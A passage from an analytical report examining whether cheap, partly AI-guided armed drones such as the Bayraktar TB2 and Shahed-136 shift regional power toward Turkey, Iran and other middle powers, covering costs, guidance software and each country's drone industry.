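# Cheap AI-enabled drones and the power of Turkey, Iran and other middle powers

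## The claim that cheap drones empower middle powers

Turkey and Iran lack air forces to match the great powers', but both build armed drones, uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons or explosives, for far less than a fighter jet costs. Turkey has flown them over Syria, Iraq and Libya. Iran launched thousands at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Both countries also supply drones to others. Many analysts conclude from this record that cheap drones let middle powers shift the balance of power in their regions and attract new partners without the wealth that air power used to require.

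The claim has been made in weaker and stronger forms. Rogers (2021), in *Iran and Turkey have become drone powers*, warned of "middle powers emboldened to project themselves into bigger conflicts". Soliman (2022), in *Drones are re-engineering the geopolitics of the Middle East*, argued that low-cost domestic production allowed Ankara and Tehran to pursue their foreign policies despite weak economies. By July 2026 the commentator John Robb was making a much stronger claim in his newsletter, that medium-sized powers with drones had "fought superpowers to a standstill" (Robb 2026). A state can become bolder, or save money, without becoming able to hold off a superpower, so evidence for one version may not support the others.

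### Middle powers and drone states

The term "middle power" is old but has never had an agreed meaning. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces it to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who placed a class of states between the great and the small, each strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. Patrick finds no accepted threshold or list today. Isachenko (2024) describes a loose understanding in which a middle power has some economic, geographic, demographic or military weight, though a small state can also qualify by being active abroad.

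Patrick adds a test of conduct, under which an effective middle power helps to solve common problems and defends international law. Turkey, a member of the G20 group of large economies, is among his candidates. Iran is outside the G20 and would struggle to pass the test. But the argument about drones concerns what a state can do, whatever its motives. For that purpose, a middle power is a state that can shape its own region but lacks the global reach of the United States or China, and both Turkey and Iran qualify. Since by this definition they already have some regional influence, the claim that drones empower them is meaningful only if drones increase that influence.

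Drones are supposed to change the regional balance, meaning the relative ability of states in a region to win wars against each other or coerce each other. Because the balance is relative, it can stay the same even as a new weapon spreads through the region. Soliman describes Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates building up their own drone fleets and anti-drone defences in response to Turkey and Iran.

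Rogers put the number of countries with military drone programmes at about 102 in early 2021. A drone state, in the narrower sense used here, designs, mass-produces, uses and exports armed drones. Nigeria has ordered 43 Turkish drones, according to *Bayraktar TB2*, from the trade publication Shephard Media, but it is still a customer. If Turkey stopped sending parts and munitions, Nigeria would have few ways to replace them.

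Turkey and Iran became the standard examples because both do all four things and because they started from different positions. Bazoobandi (2025), in *Emerging Defence Technologies in the Middle East*, presents them as contrasting models. Turkey has belonged to NATO since 1952 and built its arms industry with access to Western technology and open markets. Iran turned to home production after the 1979 revolution and the sanctions that followed, and it relies on copying foreign designs and on networks of intermediary companies that obtain restricted parts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Iran's first drone, the Mohajer-1, dates from 1985, when Iran needed to watch Iraqi movements at the front. Over time Iran became a leading supplier to allied Shiite militias.

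If drones strengthened both Turkey, a NATO member, and Iran, a state under sanctions, the weapon itself becomes a more likely cause than either country's circumstances. But analysts chose these two countries after their drones had become famous, so a fair test would count the states that built drones and gained little. It would also take into account what governments want from drones, since regional power is only one possible aim. *Unusual middle power activism and regime survival*, an academic article on Turkey, examines how making, exporting and using drones helps a government stay in office.

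### Two weapons

Turkey's best-known drone is the Bayraktar TB2, a small propeller aircraft made by the private company Baykar. It has a 12-metre wingspan and a maximum take-off weight of 700 kg, according to Baykar's page *Bayraktar TB2*. It takes off, cruises and lands by itself, but a crew in a truck-mounted control station carries out attacks, with one person at a pilot's console and another operating the camera and weapons. The aircraft can carry 150 kg of sensors and weapons, and it circles for 18 hours or more while its camera transmits live video. When the crew members find a target, they can mark it with a laser and release a small guided munition. The aircraft then flies home and can be used again. Shephard Media estimates that the standard version costs about $5.4 million per aircraft and that 31 countries operate it.

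The Shahed-136, Iran's best-known drone, flies only once. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a technical profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a short-burning rocket launches the drone from a container on a truck, which can hold several, before a small engine with a rear propeller takes over. Reed (2026), in *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, gives a launch weight of about 200 kg, a speed of about 185 km/h and a price of $20,000 to $50,000. No pilot watches through a camera. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, explains that in the basic model, satellite navigation and inertial sensors (instruments that track the drone's own motion) guide it to coordinates the crew entered before launch, where the warhead explodes. Published figures for range and warhead weight vary. Reed cites 1,000 to 2,500 km and 40 to 90 kg, while Iran Watch, which tracks Iranian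 weapons programmes, lists 2,500 km and 40 to 50 kg. At Reed's speed, a flight of 2,000 km takes nearly eleven hours.

The TB2 and the Shahed-136 therefore serve different purposes. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026), by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, compares drones by what each type replaces. It treats drones like the TB2 as substitutes for surveillance aircraft, helicopters and the planes that support ground troops, mostly against enemies without good air defences, and the Shahed-136 as closer to a cruise missile or artillery. The two also differ in reach. Soliman puts the distance between a TB2 and its remote pilot at up to 185 miles (about 300 km), so a government that wants to use it far from home usually needs a friendly host near the fighting. Iran can fire a Shahed-136 at Israel or the Gulf states from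 its own territory.

Small quadcopters and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers through video goggles, can cost a few hundred dollars and cause much of the killing at the front in Ukraine. They matter less to regional reach because most fly only tens of kilometres. A state can get round that limit if it has allies near the target. In March 2026 an Iran-backed militia used FPV drones to hit a parked American helicopter near Baghdad, as Horowitz and Kahn recount in Asia Times (2026).

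### What to call them

Writers use different terms for the same weapons, which can mislead anyone comparing their figures. Horowitz and Kahn call the Shahed-136 a one-way attack drone, and they also call its American copy, LUCAS, a "loitering munition". The Takshashila Institution classifies the whole Shahed family as propeller-driven cruise missiles. In *Clear Warning* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, James Page argues that the Shahed-136 is a loitering munition and not a drone, because drones are aircraft that their users mean to recover. He also objects to "one-way attack drone", because the weapon can manoeuvre in any direction, and to "kamikaze drone", because it has no pilot to die in the attack.

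Page is right that reuse is the important distinction. "Loitering munition" is still an awkward name for the basic Shahed-136, which flies to a point fixed in advance rather than circling over an area and waiting for a target. From here on, "drone" covers any uncrewed aircraft. An armed surveillance drone, such as the TB2, is a reusable, remotely piloted aircraft that can watch an area for many hours and fire small guided weapons. Specialists call it a MALE (medium-altitude long-endurance) drone. A one-way attack drone, such as the Shahed-136, destroys itself on its target. The term applies here whether or not a source calls the weapon a loitering munition.

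This distinction affects how the evidence should be interpreted. Losing 24 drones is serious if they were American Reapers, which are large armed surveillance drones, but routine if they were Shaheds. Similarly, a TB2's success against tanks is not evidence that a Shahed-136 can exhaust a city's air defences.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the claim that cheap drones empower middle powers rests on six premises.

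1. The weapons are cheap, precise and increasingly autonomous. Horowitz calls this combination "precise mass": large numbers of low-cost weapons that are also accurate. Autonomy here runs from an ordinary autopilot to terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight without a pilot.
2. Middle powers can produce them in quantity. A country that imports its drones depends on the seller, and a country that builds a few dozen cannot replace its losses in a long war.
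3. Defenders cannot stop them affordably. A defender may shoot down most of the drones and still be in trouble, if each interception costs far more than the drone or if interceptors run out.
4. Their use changes the outcome of wars and disputes. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, with the same soldiers, missiles, money and allies but no drones.
5. Supplying them brings influence and new alignments. An alignment is cooperation between states on security, with or without a treaty. An alliance is an alignment with a formal promise of help in war.
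6. Export controls cannot prevent this. The main control is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement of 35 states, begun in 1987, to restrict exports of missiles and large drones.

Some premises of the claim could be true while others are false. Low prices and large output show that drones will be common, but drones shift a regional balance only if they also change the outcomes of conflicts. They might do so even where defences against them are affordable, if the opponent has not bought any. Shephard Media observes that the TB2 succeeded in Nagorno-Karabakh and in the early months of the war in Ukraine on battlefields with substandard air defence, and that it achieved much less as the war in Ukraine went on. Drone sales could win friends for Turkey even if its drones had never decided a war, since a government may want them to fight insurgents or to impress its own public.

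If export controls cannot stop Iran from acquiring parts and passing on designs, they probably cannot stop Iran's rivals from acquiring the same weapon. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* lists the United States and China among those that have already copied the Shahed. The easier a weapon is for others to obtain, the sooner a middle power loses the advantage of having it.

### Change or continuity

Horowitz and Kahn are the best-known proponents of the view that cheap drones are changing who holds power. They argue that precise mass gives "great power competitors, and minor powers alike", as well as armed groups, the accurate long-range firepower that only a few rich states used to have. They see Iran's record as an example of what a mid-tier military can achieve. Their thesis is broader than the claim about middle powers and only partly supports it. They write that the same weapons could serve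 the most powerful countries equally well, given the investment, and the Pentagon took just eighteen months to get LUCAS through its purchasing system. Their account of war could be right even if Turkey and Iran do not keep an advantage.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested the idea of a "drone revolution", including the belief that drones strengthen weak and poor actors, against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and rejected it. They argue that air warfare is still a contest between attackers who hide and defenders who search, and that drones need expensive supporting equipment and skilled people to survive in it. Turkey could still have gained from its drones under this argument, since Soliman notes that Turkish forces flew them with KORAL, a long-range electronic warfare system, which is the kind of support Calcara and colleagues describe. The same argument implies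 that a poor state that buys a dozen TB2s and nothing else is much less likely to gain.

The article *The drone revolution?* argues that the debate sorts analysts into proponents and sceptics with little room in between. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides study different drones and wars. Calcara and colleagues limited their 2022 study to drones of more than 600 kg, the TB2's class, and to wars that began before 2021. Horowitz and Kahn base their case mainly on one-way attack drones, which Russia and Ukraine have used in great numbers since 2022 and Iran in 2026. One such drone, the Shahed-136, weighs about 200 kg. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023), also by Calcara and his co-authors, calls armed surveillance drones such as the Reaper and the TB2 an evolution in warfare, but that judgement does not cover the Shahed.

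## What "cheap" means and what AI adds

The first premise is that the new weapons are cheap, precise and increasingly autonomous. "Cheap" usually refers to the price of one aircraft. A government also pays for the crews, ground stations and intelligence that make the aircraft useful, and for every drone that misses or never arrives, so destroying a target can be expensive even when each drone is cheap.

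### The price of one drone

Most accounts of the Shahed-136 repeat a price of $20,000 to $50,000, but the evidence for it is thin. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* lists the existing estimates. An Israeli missile expert suggested $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, a British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone put it closer to $80,000, and Forbes Ukraine used $50,000. CSIS settled on $35,000, the midpoint between the lowest estimate and the most commonly quoted one.

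Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that most of these estimates derive from the Russian version and that Iran pays far less. An academic in Tehran gave a figure of 6 billion rials, about $4,000, which the article could not verify. The article also estimates a cost of $7,000 from the price of LUCAS, the American copy, which is about $35,000 according to Fortune (2026). It divides that price by five because a comparison of similar tractors from American and Iranian factories suggested that the American one cost five times as much to make. This method probably understates Iran's cost, since an imported microchip costs an Iranian factory under sanctions at least as much as it costs an American one. But the comparison does show that a Shahed takes roughly the labour and materials of a farm tractor, which is a better guide to Iran's ability to keep building them than any price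 in dollars.

Russia paid much more. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, cites leaked documents from 2022 in which the price began above $370,000 per drone and fell to about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. Ukrainian military intelligence later estimated that a drone from Russia's own factory at Alabuga cost about $70,000. The Kyiv Independent warns that any figure depends on when Russia acquired the drone, whether the estimate covers the original purchase or a replacement, and whether it includes later modifications. Published figures for much the same aircraft run from $4,000 to more than $370,000 because some are factory costs in a collapsing currency and others are prices Russia agreed to pay during the war.

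Cheap accuracy came mostly from civilian electronics. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that a GPS receiver now costs 0.13% of what it did in 1980, when the US Army's portable set cost as much as a house. At today's price, manufacturers can afford to put one in a weapon that flies only once.

Shephard Media estimates that a TB2 costs $5.4 million, as much as 110 to 270 Shaheds at their usual prices, though a TB2 can be reused. Prices for newer Gulf designs are harder to find. The dossier that contains *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, from the London defence institute IISS, describes the Emirati Reach-S, which is close to the TB2 at 640 kg with a 120 kg payload, and the larger Saudi Samoom. It gives their weight and endurance but no prices, and several other projects it lists were still prototypes or waiting for a first order in late 2025. It is still unclear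 whether the Gulf states can undercut Turkey.

### The cost of a working system

A working drone system can cost much more than the aircraft itself. In 2021 Poland agreed to pay about $270 million for 24 TB2s with ground stations, munitions, training and logistical support. That is $11.25 million per aircraft, about twice Shephard's estimate for the aircraft alone. Larger drones cost even more. IISS reports that in 2023 Saudi Arabia signed a multibillion-dollar contract for dozens of Akıncıs, Baykar's heavier armed drone, with much of the production to take place in Saudi Arabia. Even if the contract were worth only $2 billion and covered 100 aircraft, that would be $20 million each.

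The cost per flight of a reusable drone also depends on how long it survives. If a $5.4 million TB2 lasts 100 flights on average, each flight costs $54,000 in aircraft, close to the price of one Shahed. If it lasts ten, each flight costs $540,000. The same aircraft can therefore be good value against insurgents but poor value against an army with working air defences. Horowitz and Kahn similarly write that drones of this class are "not disposable".

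A one-way attack drone needs no runway, and in its basic form no pilot, but somebody still has to choose a target and plan the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes this work for the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries. Analysts and intelligence officers use satellite images, radar data and information on air defences to write a plan of 15 to 20 pages for the drone's operator. Ukraine gets some of this intelligence from allies. Iran has few satellites, and according to IISS this was one reason it built better surveillance drones in the 2000s and 2010s. A plan takes the same work whether ten drones or a hundred follow it, so the work is less of a burden for a state that launches in bulk.

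### The cost of a hit

The measure that best fits a one-way drone is the average amount an attacker spends for each target it hits:

*cost per hit = unit cost ÷ (chance of arriving × chance of hitting on arrival)*

CSIS applied a simpler version to the Ukrainian air force's reports of more than 19,000 missiles and drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 90% of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets, so at $35,000 per drone Russia spent about $350,000 per target struck. Among Russian missiles, the Kh-22, an air-launched cruise missile, appeared to be the best value, at around $1 million per target struck. But the Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kg of explosive and the Shahed about 50 kg, so each kilogram of explosive that reaches a target costs about $1,000 by missile and $7,000 by drone. The drone is cheaper against targets that 50 kg can wreck, such as a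 transformer or a fuel tank, but compares badly against a bunker.

The cost per hit depends heavily on the hit rate. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* found that the share of Shaheds getting through had risen from below 10% to about 20%, which would halve the cost per hit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives rates for individual attacks. In some very large or deep raids, only 5% of everything Russia launched hit its target, while on Russia's best day of December 2025, 45% did. At $35,000 per drone, a hit would cost $700,000 at the 5% rate and about $78,000 at the 45% rate. Both rates include cheap decoys that carry little or no explosive, so the actual cost per hit was probably somewhat lower.

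Ukraine faces similar odds when it attacks Russia. A RUSI study, summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, found that about one drone in ten reaches well-defended sites. Ukrainian officials told IISS that advanced cruise missiles, or a mixture of missiles and cheap drones, would often work better. IISS adds that very little public data is available to check the value of these attacks. A state with few cruise missiles, like Ukraine, has to compare the drone with having no long-range weapon at all.

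### When a guidance module pays for itself

Extra guidance is worth buying if it raises the chance of a hit by a larger proportion than it raises the price. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two very different drones.

| Illustrative case | Unit cost | Chance of arriving | Chance of hitting on arrival | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone against a moving vehicle, pilot steers to the end | $500 | 50% | 30% | $3,300 |
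| Same drone with a $100 terminal guidance module | $600 | 50% | 75% | $1,600 |
| Long-range drone against a building, satellite navigation only | $35,000 | 20% | 80% | $219,000 |
| Same drone with a $5,000 camera that improves its aim | $40,000 | 20% | 90% | $222,000 |
| Same drone with a $5,000 camera that helps it through jamming | $40,000 | 30% | 80% | $167,000 |

The module is easily worth its price on the small drone, because without it 70% of the drones that arrive miss. On the long-range drone, better aim is not quite worth the money, because the targets are buildings, which do not move, and the drone already hits most of those it reaches. The same $5,000 is well spent if it gets more long-range drones to the target.

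Field results for small drones are better still. CSIS reports that software for the final approach raised success rates from around 10–20% to 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells such a module for $50 to $100. At the midpoints of those success rates, a $500 drone costs about $3,300 per hit without the module and $800 with a $100 module. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who CSIS's interviewees said reach 30 to 50% without help. For a pilot at 40%, the module cuts the cost of a hit by about a third, compared with three-quarters for an average pilot. It also shortens training, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less, which helps an army that loses pilots faster than it can replace them.

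Adoption has been fast. Only a small proportion of Ukraine's drones had such systems in 2024, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that the systems began spreading to short-range drones in 2025 and to drones that fly up to about 150 miles in 2026. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance, according to a source cited in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. The Hornet is an American one-way drone with a range of more than 200 km. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives its price as $6,000.

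### What the software replaces

"AI" covers several jobs on and around a drone, and a weapon may use AI for one of them but not the others. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that machine learning spreads fastest where the task is narrow and predictable, because a small model on a small chip can handle it.

Navigating by camera lets a drone do without satellite signals, which defenders can jam with radio noise or imitate to send it off course. Software on the drone works out its position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground. Cruise missiles have used a version of this for decades, as IISS points out, and cheaper processors have now brought it to small drones. The method works less well at low altitude and where the ground has changed since the stored images were taken. Ukraine's defence ministry says its mid-range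 drones now navigate this way when GPS is unreliable, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

AI is only one answer to jamming. Russia has protected the Geran-2, its version of the Shahed-136, mainly with antennas that filter out interference, and CSIS counts a long series of improved models since 2023. The antennas help, but early in 2026 a Ukrainian air force official claimed that electronic warfare was still neutralising nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

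Terminal guidance software takes over from the pilot in the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, then one algorithm tracks it in the image and another flies the drone, so the drone can still hit its target if the pilot's radio signal fails. The software also removes a delay of two or three seconds between pilot and drone, which is long enough to miss a moving truck. It fails when the target fills too few pixels for a reliable lock. Better cameras solve this problem but cost more. CSIS reports that current systems usually hit the vehicle but cannot guarantee hitting the spot that would destroy a tank outright.

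In automatic target recognition, a model trained on labelled footage replaces the human observer. It detects an object, assigns it to a class such as "tank" or "truck", and tracks it. CSIS found that the usual recognition distance in combat had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre. Decoys, camouflage, fog and snow can defeat the software. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian crews put paint and tyres on their aircraft after a Ukrainian drone raid in 2025 so that the planes would no longer match stored images. A Ukrainian officer says in the same article that models trained on many hours of tank footage still miss tanks that people can see. Recognition errors are more serious than tracking errors because a drone that loses a target chosen by a pilot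 only misses, while one that misidentifies a target may attack a civilian lorry or a friendly unit.

Computing power limits all of these functions. Davis calculates that a small drone's battery could run a data-centre processor for only about ten seconds. Developers therefore run small models on small chips, or send the video to a computer on the ground and accept that jamming may cut the link.

Drones that coordinated with each other would replace the planners who now divide targets among pilots. In 2025 CSIS found such coordination only in small experiments. Russia does have a radio network in mass service, in which each Geran passes signals on to the next so that operators in Russia can control drones deep inside Ukraine. The network works only while enough drones are close together, and it does not let the drones make decisions jointly.

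Other software runs on the ground and does work that staff would otherwise do. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence from partners and reports from civilians on one map. Another Ukrainian program, Griselda, transcribes and analyses intercepted radio traffic, and its founder estimates that it has cut the labour by 99%. A third uses AI to predict the path of incoming drones from sightings that people send in by phone. Such systems produce bad results when the reports are wrong, and units lose access to the shared map when their internet connection fails. They can also make human approval a formality. IISS notes that Israel's Lavender, which identified people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, kept a human in the loop but still raised doubts about how much control that person had. This software depends on sensors, data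 links and trained staff across an army, so a state cannot acquire it just by buying drones.

### How much AI the best-known drones have

The evidence of AI use is thinnest for Iranian drones. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that it had examined an Iranian-made Shahed with a camera and an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer that can process images on board. IISS counts this as a sign that Iran is working on navigation that resists jamming. But one recovered drone does not show how many others have the same equipment or how well it works.

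Wreckage from Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in March 2026 suggests that Iran mostly used older guidance methods. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that the United Arab Emirates displayed the remains of three models, the Shahed-136, the Shahed-107 and the jet-powered Shahed-238. Analysts of other debris identified what may have been a Russian-built Geran-2 with jam-resistant satellite navigation. Quwa, a defence news site, reports that some drones recovered in 2026 had cameras and software that recognised targets in the last 5 to 10 km. CSIS's account of the first week mentions no such equipment. If wreckage confirms Quwa's report, Iran will have moved from drones that fly to fixed coordinates to drones that can look for their targets.

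Russia has added human control as well as software to the Geran, its version of the Shahed. By early 2026 all the main versions of the Geran could join the radio network, and many had cameras, so an operator could watch the video and redirect the drone in flight. One camera model has computer vision built in, but overall the Geran has become more like a remotely piloted aircraft than an autonomous one.

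The V2U, a smaller Russian weapon, fits the label better. Ukrainian military intelligence lists it as a loitering munition with artificial intelligence. IISS describes an attack in which several V2Us circled together before striking. Their wings had bright coloured markings, which may have helped the drones' cameras locate one another. IISS calls this potentially "rudimentary coordination", which is fair, since a simple rule for keeping distance could also produce this behaviour.

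In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 against retreating troops a year earlier. The Kargu-2 is a small rotary-wing drone with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel had not said that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or that one had selected its own target on that occasion. STM's chief executive replied that the drone could not choose and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The two statements may both be accurate, since the panel described what the weapon could do and the company described how people use it, but neither shows what happened in Libya.

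Baykar makes stronger claims for its newer aircraft. It says that the TB2T-AI, a TB2 version tested in flight in 2025, can recognise targets and find its position by camera. In December 2025 it announced that two Kızılelmas, its jet-powered combat drones, had flown in close formation autonomously. These functions are useful, and autonomous formation flight is technically hard. But the TB2 made its name in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2019 and 2020, with crews on the ground watching the video and deciding when to fire.

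The Hornet has gone furthest toward autonomy among drones in mass use. Janes says its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Developers and soldiers told Euromaidan Press that it is still hard to make large numbers of drones that reliably do everything from navigation to the final decision without human supervision. They described drones that perform single tasks autonomously.

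### Which effects needed AI

Fixed targets needed the simplest guidance. Satellite navigation was enough to reach the refineries, power plants and airports that Iran attacked in 2026. The TB2 needed a good camera, a laser and a remote pilot to destroy tanks and air defence vehicles. Russia has recently become able to hit moving targets with Gerans, mainly by using radio links to operators. The software of 2015 would have been enough for all of this if radios and cameras had been as cheap then as they are now.

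Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines is different. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, which draws on an interview with an Azov corps officer, describes drone strikes on trucks and fuel tankers up to 150 miles behind the front. Fixed coordinates are useless against moving trucks, and at that distance a pilot can easily lose the link to the drone. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with these drones by mid-2026. Without terminal guidance, Ukraine could still have hit some convoys, but hardly at this rate or with $6,000 weapons.

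The best evidence that AI matters therefore comes from an American drone used in Ukraine, and the first premise fits Turkey and Iran unevenly. Both have accurate weapons that are cheap or fairly cheap, but neither has yet shown autonomy that changed a battle. This lack of autonomy may matter more as their opponents learn to jam, because jamming makes drones that depend on a satellite signal or a distant pilot less useful.

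The software may also be harder to copy than the aircraft. Ukrainian engineers told CSIS that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes its software much slower to copy. Open-source vision models make it cheap to start, but they improve with combat footage, which Ukraine has been collecting in its Delta system for years. Stepanenko thinks even Russia has no equivalent system yet. Turkey and Iran would need to gather such footage in their own wars or get it from a partner.

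## How a middle power becomes a drone state

The second premise is that middle powers can build armed drones in large numbers. Turkey has done so through a private company close to the government, and Iran through military organisations that copied foreign aircraft. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could easily afford to do the same, yet they have been slow to field complex drones of their own. Ukraine built a mass industry while Russia was attacking its factories. These differences suggest that a state needs more than money to build drones at scale.

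### Turkey

Baykar is a family company run by Selçuk Bayraktar, a son-in-law of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and his brother Haluk. Eralp's *Turkey’s Drone Industry at a Strategic Crossroads* (2026) attributes Baykar's growth to steady government support, privileged access to research and development, and export rules that put influence ahead of regulation. Baykar says it has paid for every project itself, a statement repeated in Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026). That may be true of the aircraft, but when Baykar's jet-powered Kızılelma drone shot down a target in a November 2025 test, it used a radar from Aselsan, which a foundation of the Turkish armed forces controls, and a missile from TÜBİTAK SAGE, a state research institute.

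The government had political reasons to be patient. *Unusual middle power activism and regime survival* argues that home-built drones strengthen Erdoğan's rule by feeding pride in Turkish technology, securing the border and supporting a more independent foreign policy. Turkey could also test the aircraft in war. Its forces flew the TB2 against Kurdish fighters in northern Syria in 2018, a year before it appeared in Libya. A Turkish general, Osman Erbaş, reportedly worked with Selçuk Bayraktar on its development and testing. Complaints from the front could reach the designers without going through a foreign supplier.

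Output of Baykar's TB2 grew quickly and then levelled off. Shephard Media's *Baykar ramps up TB2 production capacity, pins faith in Ukraine* reports that the company built one a month at first and 20 a month by August 2022. Haluk Bayraktar planned to reach 500 TB2s and 40 Akıncıs a year by 2023, according to Report.az's *Turkiye to increase production of Bayraktar TB2 by 2.5 times* (2022). In December 2026 his brother Selçuk put yearly production at 250 TB2s and 60 Akıncıs, according to Güneş's *Selçuk Bayraktar KIZILELMA üretim hedefini duyurdu* (2026). TB2 production has therefore barely risen in four years, and the growth has come from the heavier Akıncı. The Akıncı figure may reflect factory capacity more than deliveries, since Army Recognition's *Türkiye's Baykar Ramps Up Akinci Combat Drone Production Toward 120 Units* (2026) reports that Baykar had delivered 110 in total by January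 2026 and planned to reach only 120 by the end of the year.

Foreign buyers keep these production lines open. Baykar (2026) reported revenue of $2.5 billion for 2025, of which $2.2 billion, or 88%, came from exports. The remaining sales, about $300 million to customers in Turkey, would support only a much smaller factory.

Other Turkish arms makers' exports have grown even faster than Baykar's. Haberler's *Savunma ve havacılık sanayisi ihracatı 2025'te ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026), using exporters' data, puts Turkey's defence and aerospace exports at $2.3 billion in 2020 and $10.0 billion in 2025. Baykar accounted for a third of these exports in 2023, a quarter in 2024 and, on these figures, 22% in 2025. Turkey's arms companies are still modest in size. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE* (2026) reports that five Turkish firms were on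 the list of the world's 100 largest arms companies for 2025, all ranked below the top Emirati firm.

Baykar moved in steps to aircraft that were harder to build. The Akıncı, unveiled in 2019, weighs up to 6,000 kg at take-off, more than eight times as much as the TB2, and carries 1,500 kg, ten times the load. The Turkish air force received it first, and the army followed in April 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *Akinci UAS inducted into Turkish Army*). The jet-powered Kızılelma carries a similar load, and its shape makes it harder to see on radar. Baykar published the first images of it in July 2021, first flew it in December 2022 and delivered the first three in November 2026, after 600 test and training flights.

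Baykar said the Kızılelma made Turkey the first country to put an unmanned fighter into service. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) points out that China fielded its own jet-powered combat drone, the GJ-11, in 2025. Selçuk Bayraktar wants to build 100 Kızılelmas a year, but the Turkish military has only three so far.

Turkey has done less with small, expendable drones. Skydagger, a company that Baykar supports, began making FPV drones in 2024 and can now build 120,000 a year, according to Daily Sabah. Xinhua's *Türkiye aims to produce 5 mln UAVs within 5 yrs* (2026) reported that the chief of the general staff announced a goal in September 2026 of producing 5 million drones within five years. That averages a million a year, more than eight times Skydagger's capacity, so other factories would have to supply most of them.

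### Iran

Iran's drone programme began with model aeroplanes during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Its fighter jets could not gather enough reconnaissance, so universities, military institutes and volunteers mounted cameras, and sometimes rocket-propelled grenades, on radio-controlled aircraft. IISS's *Uninhabited Middle East* dates the first Iranian drones with live video to the last part of the war. For the next two decades Iran gave priority to missiles and spent much less on drones.

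In the late 2000s the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military organisation, wanted drones that could both find targets for its missiles and carry out attacks. It turned to Shahed Aviation Industries, which had until then refurbished light helicopters. Shahed's engineers copied an Israeli Hermes 200 surveillance drone that had crash-landed in Iran to make the Shahed 123. They then enlarged it into the Shahed 129, which first flew in 2012 and later carried weapons.

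The Shahed-136 came about in the same way. In the mid-2010s the company copied Israel's Harpy, a one-way drone that homes in on enemy radar signals, and gave the copy satellite navigation. This drone, the Shahed-131, became the Shahed-136 with a bigger airframe and a stronger engine. Enlarging a design saves work because engineers have fewer new problems to solve at once when they start from an aircraft that already flies. Satellite navigation probably saved more, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radar-seeking sensor, the hardest part of a Harpy to build.

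Copying has worked less well for bigger and more complex aircraft. In 2013 HESA, a manufacturer under the defence ministry, unveiled the Fotros, a large surveillance drone that resembles Israel's Heron, but it is unclear whether Iranian forces adopted it widely. The IRGC announced a full-size copy of the American RQ-170, a stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011, but nobody outside Iran knows what became of the project. Iran's surveillance drones have weaker sensors than Turkish ones and still fly on smuggled Austrian engines. Iran has tested a surveillance drone with a turboprop, a more powerful type of engine used in the Akıncı, but does not yet operate one.

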